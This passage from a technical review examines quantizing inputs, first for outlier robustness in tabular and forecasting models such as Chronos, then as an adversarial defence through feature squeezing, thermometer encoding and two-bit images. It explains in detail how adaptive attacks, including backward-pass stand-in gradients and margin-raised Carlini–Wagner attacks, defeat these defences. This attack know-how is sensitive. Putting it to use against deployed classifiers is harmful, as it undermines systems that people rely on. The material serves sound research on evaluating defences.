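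Ye and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison of treatments, on 26 classification and 12 regression datasets with five kinds of neural network. They tuned each combination of dataset, network and treatment over 100 trials, then trained the chosen version 15 times. The table gives average classification accuracy, excluding datasets where all treatments practically tied.

| Network | Min–max scaling | Standardization | Smooth clipping | Ranks mapped to a bell curve | Piecewise-linear bins |
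|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 80.5% | 81.6% | 81.9% | **82.7%** | 82.6% |
| MLP | 81.5% | 81.9% | 82.3% | 81.6% | **82.8%** |
| MLP-PLR | 82.1% | 82.1% | 82.3% | **82.7%** | 82.1% |
| RealMLP | **83.9%** | 83.3% | 83.8% | 83.7% | 83.3% |
| ResNet | 81.5% | 81.9% | **82.5%** | 81.6% | 82.4% |

Piecewise-linear bins resemble a thermometer code, except that the last non-zero entry is a fraction showing how far the value lies into its bin. They use equal-frequency thresholds but don't round the value, so they are not strictly quantization.

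Smooth clipping beat standardization with all five networks, by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. Bins and ranks each beat smooth clipping with only two of the five. Min–max scaling, in which a single extreme value can squeeze the other values into a narrow range, came last or joint last with four networks but first with RealMLP. Results on regression were just as mixed, although bins clearly beat smooth clipping with RealMLP, explaining 73.6% of the variance against 68.9%. These differences may have little to do with outliers, because the treatments also change the shape of skewed columns, and Ye and colleagues did not add outliers of known size.

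*ConTextTab* (2025) compares binning and clipping more directly, in a model that makes predictions for new tables without retraining. The paper tests clipping the tails at the 0.1%, 0.5% and 2% quantiles, and separately tests 16 bins, which it notes also clip, at about the 3% mark. Both the bins and the 2% clipping slightly reduced quality. But in one benchmark, clipping limited the worst scores on a dataset with outliers so extreme that no model beat a constant guess. This test seems to concern the values the model predicts more than its inputs, however.

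*MultiTab* (2025), a benchmark for tabular models, converts every numerical column to evenly spread ranks, citing earlier reports that this reduces the impact of outliers. Every model receives the converted data, so the benchmark's scores can't be used to measure how much the conversion helps.

The evidence on tabular data is thin. None of these studies tests the same model with equal-width bins, equal-frequency bins, clipped values and ranks after adding a known number of outliers of known size. The studies support handling extreme values in some way, but they don't support the claim that rounding works better than clipping.

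### Forecasts from binned values

Some forecasting models turn numbers into tokens from a fixed set, as a language model does with words. The best-known is *Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024). It divides a series by s, the mean absolute value of its history, and assigns each result to one of 4,094 evenly spaced bins from −15 to 15. The outermost bins are open-ended, so any value above 15 gets the last token. In the original units, the model can represent values up to 15s, and the bins are 30s/4,093 apart.

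The last bin doesn't give Chronos bounded influence, because the outlier also raises s. In a history of 512 readings between 0.5 and 1.5 that average 1, changing one reading to 1,000 raises s to about 3. Dividing the outlier by s gives about 339, far above 15, so it gets the last token, which stands for 15s, or about 44 in the original units. The bins are still 0.02 apart. If the reading is 1,000,000 instead, s is almost 2,000 and the bins are 14 apart, so all the ordinary readings end up in the same bin. This is the equal-width failure again, but Chronos has so many bins that it takes a far larger outlier to cause it.

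In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) compared Chronos with Chronos-Bolt, a successor that takes continuous values, on a sine wave with added outliers. They varied first the size of the outliers and then their number, and repeated the test 30 times. Because Chronos-Bolt normally processes values in groups of 16, they also trained a version that takes them one at a time, like Chronos.

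Chronos forecast the wave better than Chronos-Bolt when the outliers were few and fairly small, and Chronos-Bolt got steadily worse as the outliers grew. Yu and colleagues trace this to how each model represents numbers internally. Chronos learns a separate vector (a list of numbers) for every token, so a large value need not have a large vector. In Chronos-Bolt, large values produce large vectors, which outweigh the rest of the history. However, Chronos was less consistent and sometimes forecast an outlier itself.

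This is the best evidence here that binned inputs can help against outliers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of binning. Yu and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the two models' different training objectives, and they did not test Chronos-Bolt with clipped inputs. As outliers became more numerous, the standard Chronos-Bolt, which takes values in groups of 16, performed better than the version that takes them one at a time, so averaging over neighbouring values also offers some protection.

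The advantage disappears on real data. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 forecasting models on six datasets of energy, electricity and weather readings. One of the faults they introduced adds a spike, burst or brief shift to the part of the history that matters most for the forecast, and distorts its timing. It raised the median error by 3% for Chronos, which quantizes its input, and by 2% for Moirai and 8% for TimesFM, which take continuous values. The error rose by no more than 18% for any model, and did not rise at all for several simple ones.

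When the fault instead altered the trend and seasonal pattern of the history and removed blocks of readings, the median error rose by 69,000% for Chronos and 46,000% for Moirai. A lasting change like this is not an outlier in the usual sense, so anyone claiming robustness to "bad readings" needs to specify how long they last as well as how large they are.

Ansari and colleagues also show that the upper limit of the range can hide real events. They built series that are zero except for a spike of 1 every 10, 20 or 50 steps. The largest values Chronos can represent are then 1.5, 0.75 and 0.3, so it cannot reproduce the spikes in the second and third series. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) describes a similar problem with share prices, where extreme returns fall into a few outer bins and the resulting forecasts add disproportionately to the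 error on volatile days. *Small Vocabularies, Big Gains* (2025) compares bin spacings, including a possible compromise with narrow bins near zero and wider ones further out.

Newer models mostly avoid bins. *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* (2026) calls quantization "a marginal approach" among current time-series models. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026), for example, feeds groups of continuous values to the network. According to *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), Chronos-2 first applies arcsinh((y − a)/b), where a and b come from the series' history. The arcsinh function compresses large numbers without rounding or capping them, so 10 becomes 3.0 and 1,000 becomes 7.6.

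### When the extreme value is real

Suppose the 1,000 in the table of six values was correct, and its answer was also 1,000. A straight line would then fit the raw values perfectly. With three equal-frequency bins, 60 and 1,000 become the same input, and the best prediction for both under squared error is 530, which is off by 470 each time. Clipping also loses information about how large a value is. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* gives the example of the richest households. Their incomes are genuine, so capping them changes the population the data describe.

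This matters most in systems meant to detect extreme values. A fraudulent payment may stand out only by its amount, and a failing bearing only by how strongly it vibrates. Equal-width bins, the worst choice in the earlier example, have an advantage here because they leave 1,000 in a bin of its own, while equal-frequency bins group it with ordinary values by design. *The Impact of Discretization Method on the Detection of Six Types of Anomalies in Datasets* (2020) studies this choice of bins for systems that detect unusual records.

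Saturation can also hide faults. A simple range check would catch a heart rate of 640 as an error. But once the quantizer has turned it into 200, neither the model nor anyone who inspects its inputs can distinguish it from a real reading from a patient in serious trouble. The range check therefore has to come before the quantizer, and a separate input to the model can flag that the original reading was out of range.

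## Why did coarse inputs look like a strong defence, and what did stronger tests find?

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers reported strong protection from feature squeezing, thermometer encoding and two-bit images, all of which make inputs coarser. Unlike a faulty sensor, an attacker can adapt to a quantizer, but the attacks in these early tests mostly ignored it or handled it poorly. Researchers soon used stronger attacks to find adversarial examples for feature squeezing and thermometer encoding. In the two-bit tests, judging by the published figures, rounding seems to have erased most of the attack before it reached the network.

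### Feature squeezing

In April 2017, Xu and colleagues introduced feature squeezing, which uses rounding to detect attacks instead of withstanding them. The system classifies each image and a "squeezed" copy with fewer colours or less detail, and rejects the image if the two predictions differ a lot. A clean photograph of a dog should still be classified as a dog after rounding, but an adversarial perturbation may stop working.

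The detector compares two predictions by adding up the absolute differences between their class probabilities. Suppose the network gives an image a 90% chance of being a dog and a 10% chance of being a truck, but gives the rounded copy 20% and 80%. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. If there are several squeezed copies, the detector uses the highest of their scores. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of the clean images in their training set exceeded it.

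Their detectors combined rounding with smoothing. One filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. For colour photographs only, they added a second filter that averages similar patches from different parts of the image. They tested the detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with up to eleven attacks, each applied to 100 images. The table shows the share of successful adversarial examples that each detector caught.

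| Dataset | Full detector | False alarms | Best result with rounding alone | Best result with smoothing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | **98.2%** | 4.0% | 90.3% (2 levels) | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | **84.5%** | 4.9% | 44.6% (16 levels) | 83.6% |
| ImageNet | **85.9%** | 8.3% | 75.1% (8 levels) | 81.6% |

Rounding helped on the digits, but on CIFAR-10 the median filter accounted for nearly all the improvement. Another early result did not involve rounding. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu and colleagues, 2017) reported 98.80% detection accuracy on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10. According to *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017), that detector compared the original image only with a smoothed copy.

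The attackers in these tests had full access to the network but did not know that images would be rounded. They optimized each perturbation for an unrounded image, so rounding often undid it. When Xu and colleagues rounded the adversarial images before classifying them, accuracy rose from 13.0% to 62.7% on MNIST with two levels, and from 2.3% to 44.8% on CIFAR-10 with 16 levels. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.1 and 1.7 percentage points, respectively.

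The attacker's ignorance also made rounding look better than adversarial training, because the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained network but lacked a vital fact about the system with the quantizer. Under a PGD attack on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, an ordinary network behind a two-level quantizer scored 87.6%, and an adversarially trained network without a quantizer scored 14.8%.

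The detector did worst on two of the oldest attacks. On CIFAR-10 it caught 21% of the successful examples from the fast gradient sign method and 55% of those from the basic iterative method, but at least 98% of those from the Carlini–Wagner attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Xu and colleagues suspected that the older attacks made larger changes. That explanation fits the fast gradient sign method but not the basic iterative method, whose examples changed each value by at most 0.008 on average, compared with 0.012 or more for the ℓ∞ version of Carlini–Wagner. Attacks designed to make the smallest change may instead be easier to detect because they stop just past the classifier's decision boundary, where a little rounding can move the image back across it.

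Xu and colleagues did not recommend rounding as a defence by itself. They pointed out that an attacker who knows the rounding threshold is 0.5 can set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. A person sees a plain grey square, but the quantizer turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose. They expected their detector to catch this, because the network would give different answers for the grey square and the rounded picture.

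### Attacks that took the squeezing into account

Two months after the first version of feature squeezing appeared, He and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knew about the defence. The attack followed the gradients of the network without the quantizer. After each step, it rounded the altered image and checked whether the network misclassified it. It started from several randomly altered versions of each image and kept the smallest change that worked.

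The search succeeded on every image at nearly every number of levels, and on 99% of the digits with four levels. He and colleagues didn't limit the size of the perturbations, so these success rates alone are weak evidence about robustness. The average ℓ2 length of the successful perturbations is more informative.

| Dataset | 256 levels | 8 levels | 4 levels | 2 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.38 | 1.43 | 1.69 | 3.86 |
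| CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | not tested | not tested |

Rounding made attacks harder. On MNIST, rounding to two levels increased the size of the change an attacker needed by a factor of 2.8, while eight levels made almost no difference. On CIFAR-10, eight levels increased it by a factor of 4.4, to a length of 0.945, but that still changes each colour value by only about 4 on the 0–255 scale. He et al. describe changes of this size as imperceptible.

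These lengths are upper estimates, since a better search might find smaller changes. He and colleagues also tried a method that searches directly among rounded images. For digit images rounded to two levels, the changes it found had an average length of 7.49, almost twice the first method's average. Testing with this method alone would have made two-level rounding look almost twice as strong.

To defeat the full detector, an adversarial image also has to get nearly the same prediction with and without squeezing. He and colleagues found such images for every test image in both datasets. The changes had an average length of 4.76 on MNIST and 0.601 on CIFAR-10. A higher detection score means an image is more suspicious, but the adversarial CIFAR-10 images had an average score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 of the clean images.

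The 0.601 is surprising because fooling the whole detector should be at least as hard as fooling its rounding step. An image that passes the detector gets almost the same wrong prediction before and after rounding, so it should usually fool the rounding step alone too. The earlier search, which averaged 0.945, probably missed many smaller perturbations.

Xu and colleagues responded in the February 2018 version of their paper. They ran He and colleagues' attack against their own MNIST detector, which had a different network and a threshold of 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. With no limit on how much the images could change, the attack succeeded on 68% of them when any wrong class counted as success. When the attacker wanted one particular wrong class, it succeeded on 44% or 24%, depending on the class. Many of the successful images looked obviously tampered with. When they clipped the changes to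 at most 0.3 per pixel (an ℓ∞ limit), the success rates fell to 1%, 0% and 0%.

The 1% is weak evidence of robustness. The attack is designed to keep the perturbation's ℓ2 length small, and it does this by changing some pixels a lot. The largest change in a successful image averaged 0.79 or more. Clipping a finished perturbation to 0.3 removes the changes that pushed pixels across the threshold at 0.5. A proper test at that budget would search for perturbations that stay within 0.3 from the start. Still, part of the protection is probably real, because a change of 0.3 cannot push a nearly black or nearly white pixel across the threshold. Xu and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and wrote that robustness to adaptive attackers needed further investigation.

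In March 2018, a third test showed that an attacker didn't need to know about the detector. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, used ordinary attacks on the unsqueezed network but made them aim for a larger margin between the wrong class and the others. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting for this margin. A larger margin takes the image further past the decision boundary, so squeezing is less likely to bring it back across. Xu and colleagues had used a margin of 10. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 when Sharma and Chen raised it, counting any wrong answer as a success.

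| Margin | Images that fooled the network and passed the detector | Average ℓ2 length | Average largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0.033 |
| 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 0.073 |
| 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 0.130 |
| 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 0.243 |

On MNIST, raising the margin from 10 to 40 increased the success rate from 0% to 87%. Sharma and Chen describe the altered images as having "minimal visual distortion", but the largest changes were well above the usual budgets. A change of 0.243 is about 62 on the 0–255 scale, nearly eight times the common CIFAR-10 budget of 8. The results show that the detector's high detection rates depended on the attack's settings, but they don't show that it fails at that budget.

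Attackers who knew the defence could succeed with much smaller changes to the images. He et al. succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image with changes averaging 0.601 in ℓ2 length, about a fifth of the 2.83 that Sharma and Chen needed. The ratio is approximate because the two studies attacked somewhat different detectors.

### Thermometer encoding

Feature squeezing added rounding to a finished network, whereas Buckman and colleagues trained networks on thermometer-coded inputs. At ICLR in 2018, they reported that this raised accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 gain would have been a large advance if it had held up.

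Thermometer coding came from a theory about why adversarial examples exist. Neural networks often respond almost linearly to small changes, so thousands of slight changes in the right direction can add up to a large effect. Splitting each value into the bits of a thermometer code should make it easier for the network to respond non-linearly. Chen and colleagues instead described the code as rounding with "a fancier encoding, which was intended to break gradient descent".

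Ordinary gradient attacks don't work on thermometer codes, so Buckman and colleagues designed an attack that does, called logit-space projected gradient ascent, and tested their defence with it. They also used seven steps of this attack to generate examples for adversarial training. Their test was therefore adaptive, but the attack could still have been poor at finding adversarial examples.

### Why a quantizer hides the gradient

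A quantizer's output is flat between thresholds, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Software calculates the gradient with respect to the input by multiplying the slopes of each step, so a zero slope at the quantizer makes the whole gradient zero. Ordinary gradient attacks then fail because they use that gradient to decide how to change the input.

To find the effect of a raw pixel on the network's error, standard software multiplies two slopes:

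effect of raw pixel on error = effect of rounded pixel on error × slope of the quantizer

If the quantizer's slope is zero, the gradient with respect to the input pixel is also zero, no matter how strongly the network reacts to the rounded pixel. The fast gradient sign method then returns the original image. A tester who doesn't notice will record the model's clean accuracy as its accuracy under attack.

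This is the simplest form of gradient masking. An attacker can still create adversarial examples by pushing pixels across thresholds, but the gradient doesn't show how. Methods that don't use gradients can find these examples, as the annealing attack on weightless networks did.

### Running the quantizer forwards and a stand-in backwards

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced backward pass differentiable approximation, a simple way to recover a useful direction. The attack uses the real quantizer to calculate the network's answer. When it works backwards from the error to the pixels, it replaces the quantizer's slope with the slope of a smooth function that behaves similarly.

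For ordinary rounding, the stand-in can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. This is reasonable because a rounded pixel value is usually close to the original. The attack calculates how the error would change if the rounded value changed slightly, then adjusts the raw value in the direction that increases the error.

For example, suppose a pixel has the value 0.63. With eight levels, the network receives 4/7, and the next threshold is at 0.643. If a brighter pixel would increase the network's error, the attack raises the raw value by a small step, say 0.005. The first two steps, to 0.635 and 0.640, don't change what the network receives. The third takes the pixel past the threshold to 0.645, and the network receives 5/7. An attack using the true gradient would never have moved the pixel, because that gradient is zero between thresholds.

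A thermometer code needs a different stand-in because one pixel becomes several inputs. Athalye and colleagues replace each bit with a ramp that is zero below the bit's threshold and rises with slope 1 above it. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the value 0.7 has the code 1110, and the ramps give 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. (Rounding these numbers up recovers the code. The paper's formula rounds them down, which seems to be a slip.) The slopes at 0.7 are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the attacker can add up how the network responds to the first three bits and decide whether to raise or lower the pixel's value.

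The directions are approximate, so the attack may need more steps than it would on an ordinary network. The forward calculation should still use the real quantizer, because using the smooth function in both the forward and backward calculations means attacking a different model from the one in use. Athalye and colleagues found this many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

### The re-test of thermometer encoding

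Athalye and colleagues tested thermometer encoding on CIFAR-10, in models with and without adversarial training, at the original ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (8 on the 0–255 scale).

| Model | Buckman and colleagues' attack | Attack with the smooth stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer code, no adversarial training | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer code with adversarial training | 80% | **30%** |

Without adversarial training, the thermometer-coded model's accuracy fell to 1% at half the attack budget, which Athalye and colleagues call no measurable improvement over a standard network. For the adversarially trained version, they first reproduced the claimed 80% accuracy, then reduced it to 30% at the full budget with their own attack. An adversarially trained network with ordinary inputs kept 47% accuracy at the same budget, about 17 points more.

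*Stochastic Substitute Training* also produced adversarial examples for the thermometer-encoded network that Athalye and colleagues had trained, but with a different method. It used four substitute models, so it didn't have to calculate gradients through the encoding.

The attack used in training is probably why an adversarially trained model with a thermometer code does worse than one without it. If that attack is weak, it does not generate the worst examples within the budget, and the network learns little about those. Testing with the same weak attack then hides the problem, because the test examples resemble the training examples. Athalye and colleagues give this explanation, and the drop from 80% to 30% is consistent with it.

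But the comparison doesn't prove that thermometer codes make networks less robust, because the two networks differed both in their inputs and in the quality of the attack used to train them. Separating these effects would require training a thermometer-encoded network on examples from the stronger attack, and the paper doesn't report such a test. The 30% figure is also only an upper limit on the model's robust accuracy.

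Thermometer encoding was one of nine defences from the same conference that Athalye and colleagues examined. Seven of the nine hid useful gradients, and their new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Another of the seven was a set of image transformations for ImageNet photographs, with bit-depth reduction as a baseline. Its developers had failed to break it with white-box attacks. Athalye and colleagues attacked the bit-depth reduction using the identity function as the stand-in. Across the set, they could make the network assign every image a wrong class picked in advance, and accuracy fell to 0% even with the strongest transformation.

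### Five warning signs

A tester can often notice gradient masking without inventing a new attack. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should arouse suspicion.

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| An attack with one step beats an attack with many | The longer attack should do at least as well, so it has probably got stuck |
| An attacker without access to the model beats one with full access | Extra knowledge cannot make the best possible attack worse |
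| An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images | The attacker could replace the whole image |
| Random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses | The gradients are pointing the wrong way, or nowhere |
| A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate | The attack is probably not using the extra room |

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign before anyone attacked it with the smooth stand-in. Buckman and colleagues tested their model on adversarial examples made for an ordinary adversarially trained network. These examples reduced its accuracy to 67%, whereas their white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. The model's robust accuracy was therefore at most 67%, so the paper's own results showed that its headline figure was at least 12 points too high.

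Feature squeezing showed the third sign in Xu and colleagues' own adaptive test, where an attack that could change pixels by any amount still failed on 32% of the digits. Such an attack can turn one digit into another, so it should not fail that often. The 68% success rate therefore reflects the limits of the attack's search as well as the strength of the detector.

These signs of gradient masking are useful but not conclusive. Athalye and colleagues warn that they may not appear in every case, and with a quantizer they can also appear when there is no masking. If every input lies midway between two thresholds, increasing the attack budget has no effect until it is large enough to reach one of them, so even a perfect attack would produce a flat accuracy curve up to that point. This matters for a 2019 study that reported very flat curves.

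### The surprising results for two-bit images

In *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019) reported that reducing images to two bits per channel made networks far more robust, even without adversarial training. They trained the network on the rounded images, which feature squeezing does not do. On CIFAR-10, a network with two-bit inputs classified 82% of clean images correctly, and 79.1% under attack with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The same kind of network with ordinary inputs fell from 86.5% to 61.1%. They concluded that networks with two-bit inputs lose only about 1 to 2% of their accuracy under attack.

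The paper describes its attacks as white-box and says that the attacker knows about the rounding. But it uses only the one-step fast gradient sign method and doesn't explain how the gradient passes through the quantizer. The results for ordinary inputs suggest that the attack was weak, because a network with no defence kept 61.1% accuracy at a budget where the many-step attack in *Obfuscated Gradients* reduced the accuracy of a network with thermometer encoding but no adversarial training to 0%.

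The two-bit results point to a more specific problem. Panda and colleagues' quantizer splits the 0–255 scale into four cells of width 64 and replaces each pixel with the middle of its cell, which is 32, 96, 160 or 224. An already rounded pixel is therefore 32 away from the nearest cell boundary. If an attacker changes that pixel by less than 32 and the system rounds it again, the change disappears. A change between 32 and 96 moves the pixel by exactly one level.

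The table compares these predictions with the paper's results for full-precision networks with two-bit inputs and no adversarial training.

| Dataset | Budget on the 0–255 scale | Change to an already rounded pixel after rounding again | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | none | 82% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | none | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | none | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | just reaches the threshold | 39.6% |
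| MNIST | 0 | none | 97.8% |
| MNIST | 26 | none | 97.4% |
| MNIST | 51 | one level | 35.4% |
| MNIST | 77 | one level | 35.3% |

Accuracy stays almost flat until the budget reaches 32, then drops sharply. On MNIST, it drops sharply between budgets of 26 and 51, then stays the same up to 77. Two-bit networks with adversarial training show the same pattern. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82.7% at budgets of 8 and 16, and 43.9% at 32.

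The pattern is hard to explain if the attacker changed the original photographs. In that case, a budget of 8 could push about 19% of evenly spread pixel values across a threshold, and a budget of 16 could push about 38%, so the larger budget should have done more damage. Most likely, the attack altered images that were already rounded, and the system then rounded them again. This doesn't fully account for the results, because accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by almost three points and, under this explanation, it should not have fallen.

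If this is what happened, the results come from the half-step guarantee, and almost any network would have scored as well at the small budgets. They would apply to a system in which a camera rounds the image, an attacker makes a small change to the rounded version, and a server rounds it again. Image defences usually address an attacker who alters the scene or the original image file, and the results would not cover that threat.

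Similar results on larger datasets have the same problem. At a budget of 16, full-precision networks with two-bit inputs lost 2.4 points on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and 2.8 points on ImageNet. That budget is again too small to move an already rounded pixel to another level. Panda and colleagues say that robustness to larger budgets and to attacks with several steps requires adversarial training, so their conclusion is narrower than the 1 to 2% loss suggests.

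In the missing test, the attacker would start from the unrounded photograph, take many steps using the identity function's slope in place of the quantizer's, and stay within a budget of 8. Chen and colleagues had complained in 2018 that developers of defences that process the input usually tested them only against the attacks known at the time. A suitable attack on quantizers was known by 2019, but Panda and colleagues did not report using it.

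### Rounding in newer defences

Researchers still propose coarse inputs as a defence, including in the two 2026 examples described earlier. One claimed benefit of *QCLR* is that rounding interrupts gradients. Since the 2018 re-tests, interrupted gradients have been a reason to look for a stronger attack rather than evidence of robustness. *QCLR* rounds to the nearest 0.1, which moves a joint's coordinate by at most 0.05, so the identity function is an obvious substitute for rounding when an attacker computes gradients.

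*Dithering Defense* is harder to analyse because a slight change to one pixel can alter the output of several others. But dithering preserves average shades, so an attacker could again start by approximating it with the identity function and check each altered image against the real system. The same approach could work on the large vision models that dithering is meant to protect, because the attacker can treat the dithering and the model as a single system.

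For either method, a high score would be convincing if it held against both an attack that uses a stand-in for the rounding step and an attack that needs no gradients, each starting from the unrounded input. A high score against an attack computed on the unprotected model, or by a standard package that calculates gradients through the rounding step, would only repeat the first feature-squeezing experiment.

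## Why does it work on handwritten digits and fail on photographs?

Rounding protects a classifier of handwritten digits well against small changes to every pixel, and it barely reduces the classifier's accuracy on clean images. On colour photographs, it either protects much less or makes the classifier far less accurate. Chen and colleagues showed this on five datasets, using attacks designed to account for the quantizer. They attribute the difference to pixel values, which are nearly all close to black or white in a scanned digit but spread across the whole range in a photograph.

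### Results on five datasets

Besides MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Chen and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, which has small grey pictures of clothes in the same format as MNIST, and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. They attacked unrounded networks with PGD. For rounded networks, they ran the real quantizer forwards and a smooth stand-in backwards, the method that had defeated thermometer encoding. Their stand-in is a weighted average of all the levels c₁ to c_k, in which nearer levels count for more:

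g(x) = Σ cₜ e^(−α|x − cₜ|) / Σ e^(−α|x − cₜ|)

A larger α makes g more like the quantizer. For a single colour channel, g always increases with x. PGD with an ℓ∞ budget normally uses only the sign of the gradient, so using g in place of the quantizer should move pixels in the same direction as using the identity function.

The table compares 256 levels per channel (no rounding) with two levels. Chen and colleagues did not retrain these networks on rounded images. Perturbation budgets are on the 0–255 scale, so MNIST's usual 0.3 appears as 77.

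| Images | Training | Budget | Clean, 256 levels | Attacked, 256 levels | Clean, 2 levels | Attacked, 2 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 77 | 99.17% | 0.00% | 98.76% | **75.39%** |
| MNIST | adversarial | 77 | 98.40% | 92.72% | 98.18% | **97.32%** |
| Fashion-MNIST | ordinary | 26 | 91.18% | 0.00% | 77.18% | **38.07%** |
| Fashion-MNIST | adversarial | 26 | 86.26% | **71.53%** | 82.68% | 66.52% |
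| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 2 | 95.01% | 4.20% | 38.30% | **18.05%** |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 8 | 87.25% | **45.50%** | 74.59% | 34.30% |
| GTSRB | ordinary | 8 | 97.35% | 7.83% | 61.91% | **32.12%** |
| GTSRB | adversarial | 8 | 94.11% | **74.34%** | 68.43% | 55.55% |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 1 | 94.50% | **27.50%** | 50.80% | 24.40% |
| ImageNet | adversarial | 4 | 96.40% | 5.20% | 56.20% | **11.90%** |

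On MNIST, quantizing to two levels reduced clean accuracy by less than half a point and raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 75%. Fashion-MNIST images are also greyscale, with the same size and number of classes, but with two levels the ordinary network lost 14 points of clean accuracy and was only 38% accurate under an attack with a third of the MNIST budget. So image size and lack of colour cannot explain the good result on digits.

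The fairest comparison between rounding and adversarial training is on traffic signs, because the attack budget was the same for both networks. Rounding to two levels raised the ordinary network's accuracy under attack by 24 points, to 32%, but reduced its accuracy on clean images to 62%. Adversarial training without rounding gave 74% under attack and 94% on clean images.

Finer rounding did less harm to clean accuracy but also gave less protection. The adversarially trained traffic-sign network reached 75.66% under attack with 16 levels, 1.3 points more than without rounding. The equivalent CIFAR-10 network gained 1.7 points with 32 levels. Gains this small could easily come from the attack being weaker against rounding, since it has to approximate the gradient of a quantizer but can calculate the exact gradient of an unrounded network.

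The results for the ordinary ImageNet network are the weakest evidence in the table because the attack on it used only one step. The attack on the adversarially trained ImageNet network used ten steps and four times the budget, so that network's lower score doesn't mean that adversarial training made it weaker.

### Levels chosen from the data

Evenly spaced levels don't depend on the images, so Chen and colleagues also tried codebooks built from the training pixels. They used the two methods described at the start, one based on counting pixel values and the other on k-medoids clustering. They applied each codebook unchanged to every test image instead of fitting a new one to each image.

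The better-placed levels helped on Fashion-MNIST. Counting gave the ordinary network exactly the same scores as uniform rounding, so it probably picked black and white as well. K-medoids raised the ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 38.07% to 48.44% and its clean accuracy from 77.18% to 82.45%. The adversarially trained network reached 73.63% under attack with k-medoids, two points higher than without rounding, whereas black-and-white rounding had lowered its accuracy by five points.

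Choosing the levels from the data made little difference on colour photographs. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 46.90% with 300 colours chosen by counting and 46.68% with 300 chosen by k-medoids, close to the 47.20% it reached with 32 evenly spaced levels per channel. The adversarially trained ImageNet network gained more from 500 colours, which raised its accuracy under attack from 5.2% to only 16.0% and lowered its clean accuracy by less than two points.

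### A large gain on CIFAR-10 at a small budget

One CIFAR-10 result doesn't fit the claim that rounding fails on photographs. When Chen and colleagues retrained the ordinary network on images with two levels per channel, it kept 46.44% accuracy under attack, compared with 4.20% without rounding. Its clean accuracy was 80.38%, up from 38.30% before retraining.

| Levels per channel | Ordinary training, retrained: clean | Same network, attacked (budget 2) | Adversarial training, not retrained: clean | Same network, attacked (budget 8) |
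|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | **95.01%** | 4.20% | **87.25%** | 45.50% |
| 32 | 94.81% | 6.10% | 87.20% | **47.20%** |
| 16 | 94.22% | 13.84% | 87.09% | 47.11% |
| 8 | 92.27% | 28.13% | 86.51% | 46.80% |
| 2 | 80.38% | **46.44%** | 74.59% | 34.30% |

The gain is probably at least partly real. The attack took 40 steps and used the quantizer. Accuracy under attack also rose steadily as the number of levels fell, and a codebook of two colours gave almost the same result (46.70% under attack, with clean accuracy of 68.50%).

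A simple explanation is that coarse rounding leaves an attacker far fewer values to change. If values are evenly spread and the attacker has a budget of 2, about 48 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change level with two levels, about 340 with eight, and about 1,500 with 32.

But 46.44% is only an upper estimate of robust accuracy, and the true figure may be much lower. The attack measures how the error would respond to a slight change in a rounded value. With two levels, the value can only jump from one end of the scale to the other, and the slope of the error at one end may be a poor guide to the error at the other. A search that tries whole jumps, like the annealing attack on weightless networks, might find adversarial examples that this attack missed.

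Even if the figure is exact, other methods do better at the same budget. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared standard adversarial training with certified training on a seven-layer network with ordinary inputs. Certified training trains a network so that a program can prove its robustness. One such method, MTL-IBP, combines an ordinary attack during training with a mathematical bound on the worst case.

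| CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2 | Clean | Under attack | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels, retrained, no adversarial training | 80.38% | 46.44% | not reported |
| 256 levels, adversarial training | **88.67%** | **72.41%** | about 0% |
| 256 levels, MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | **64.41%** |

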